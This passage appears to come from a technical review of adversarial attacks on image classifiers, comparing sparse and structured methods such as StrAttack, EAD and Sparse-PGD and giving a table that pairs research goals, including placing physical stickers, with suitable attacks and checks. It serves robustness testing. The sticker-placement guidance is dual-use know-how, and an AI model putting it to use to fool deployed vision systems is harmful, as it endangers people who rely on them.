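Like StrAttack, this two-stage method selects regions and then optimises again inside them. It suggests that sparse attacks could realistically be used in physical tests to find candidate places for a sticker. However, the study did not use EAD or StrAttack, and it did not compare the chosen places with arbitrary ones. The success rate also reflects the optimisation over many views, so it is not evidence that a sparse digital perturbation would work when printed.

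### Matching the attack to the purpose

| Purpose | Suitable attack | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Test robustness to small L1 changes | L1-APGD or the L1 version of AutoAttack, with EAD as a second test | Several values of β, and success after rounding |
| Make changes that people are unlikely to notice | Carlini-Wagner, or StrAttack if fewer regions should change | A test with human viewers, and success after rounding |
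| Find a few compact regions that can change the label | GSE, or ATOS if the largest change must stay small | Number of clusters as well as changed pixels |
| Compare with earlier structured attacks | StrAttack with non-overlapping groups | Mask size, τ relative to γ, and the same images for every attack |
| Find out whether a shape of a given size can fool the classifier | Sparse-PGD with that shape as the template | Several random starts, and Sparse-RS as a second attack |
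| Choose where to put a real sticker | An L1 or group penalty limited to the object's surface | Other positions of the same size |
| Test a real sticker | A patch optimised over many views | Printed copies at different distances, angles and light levels |
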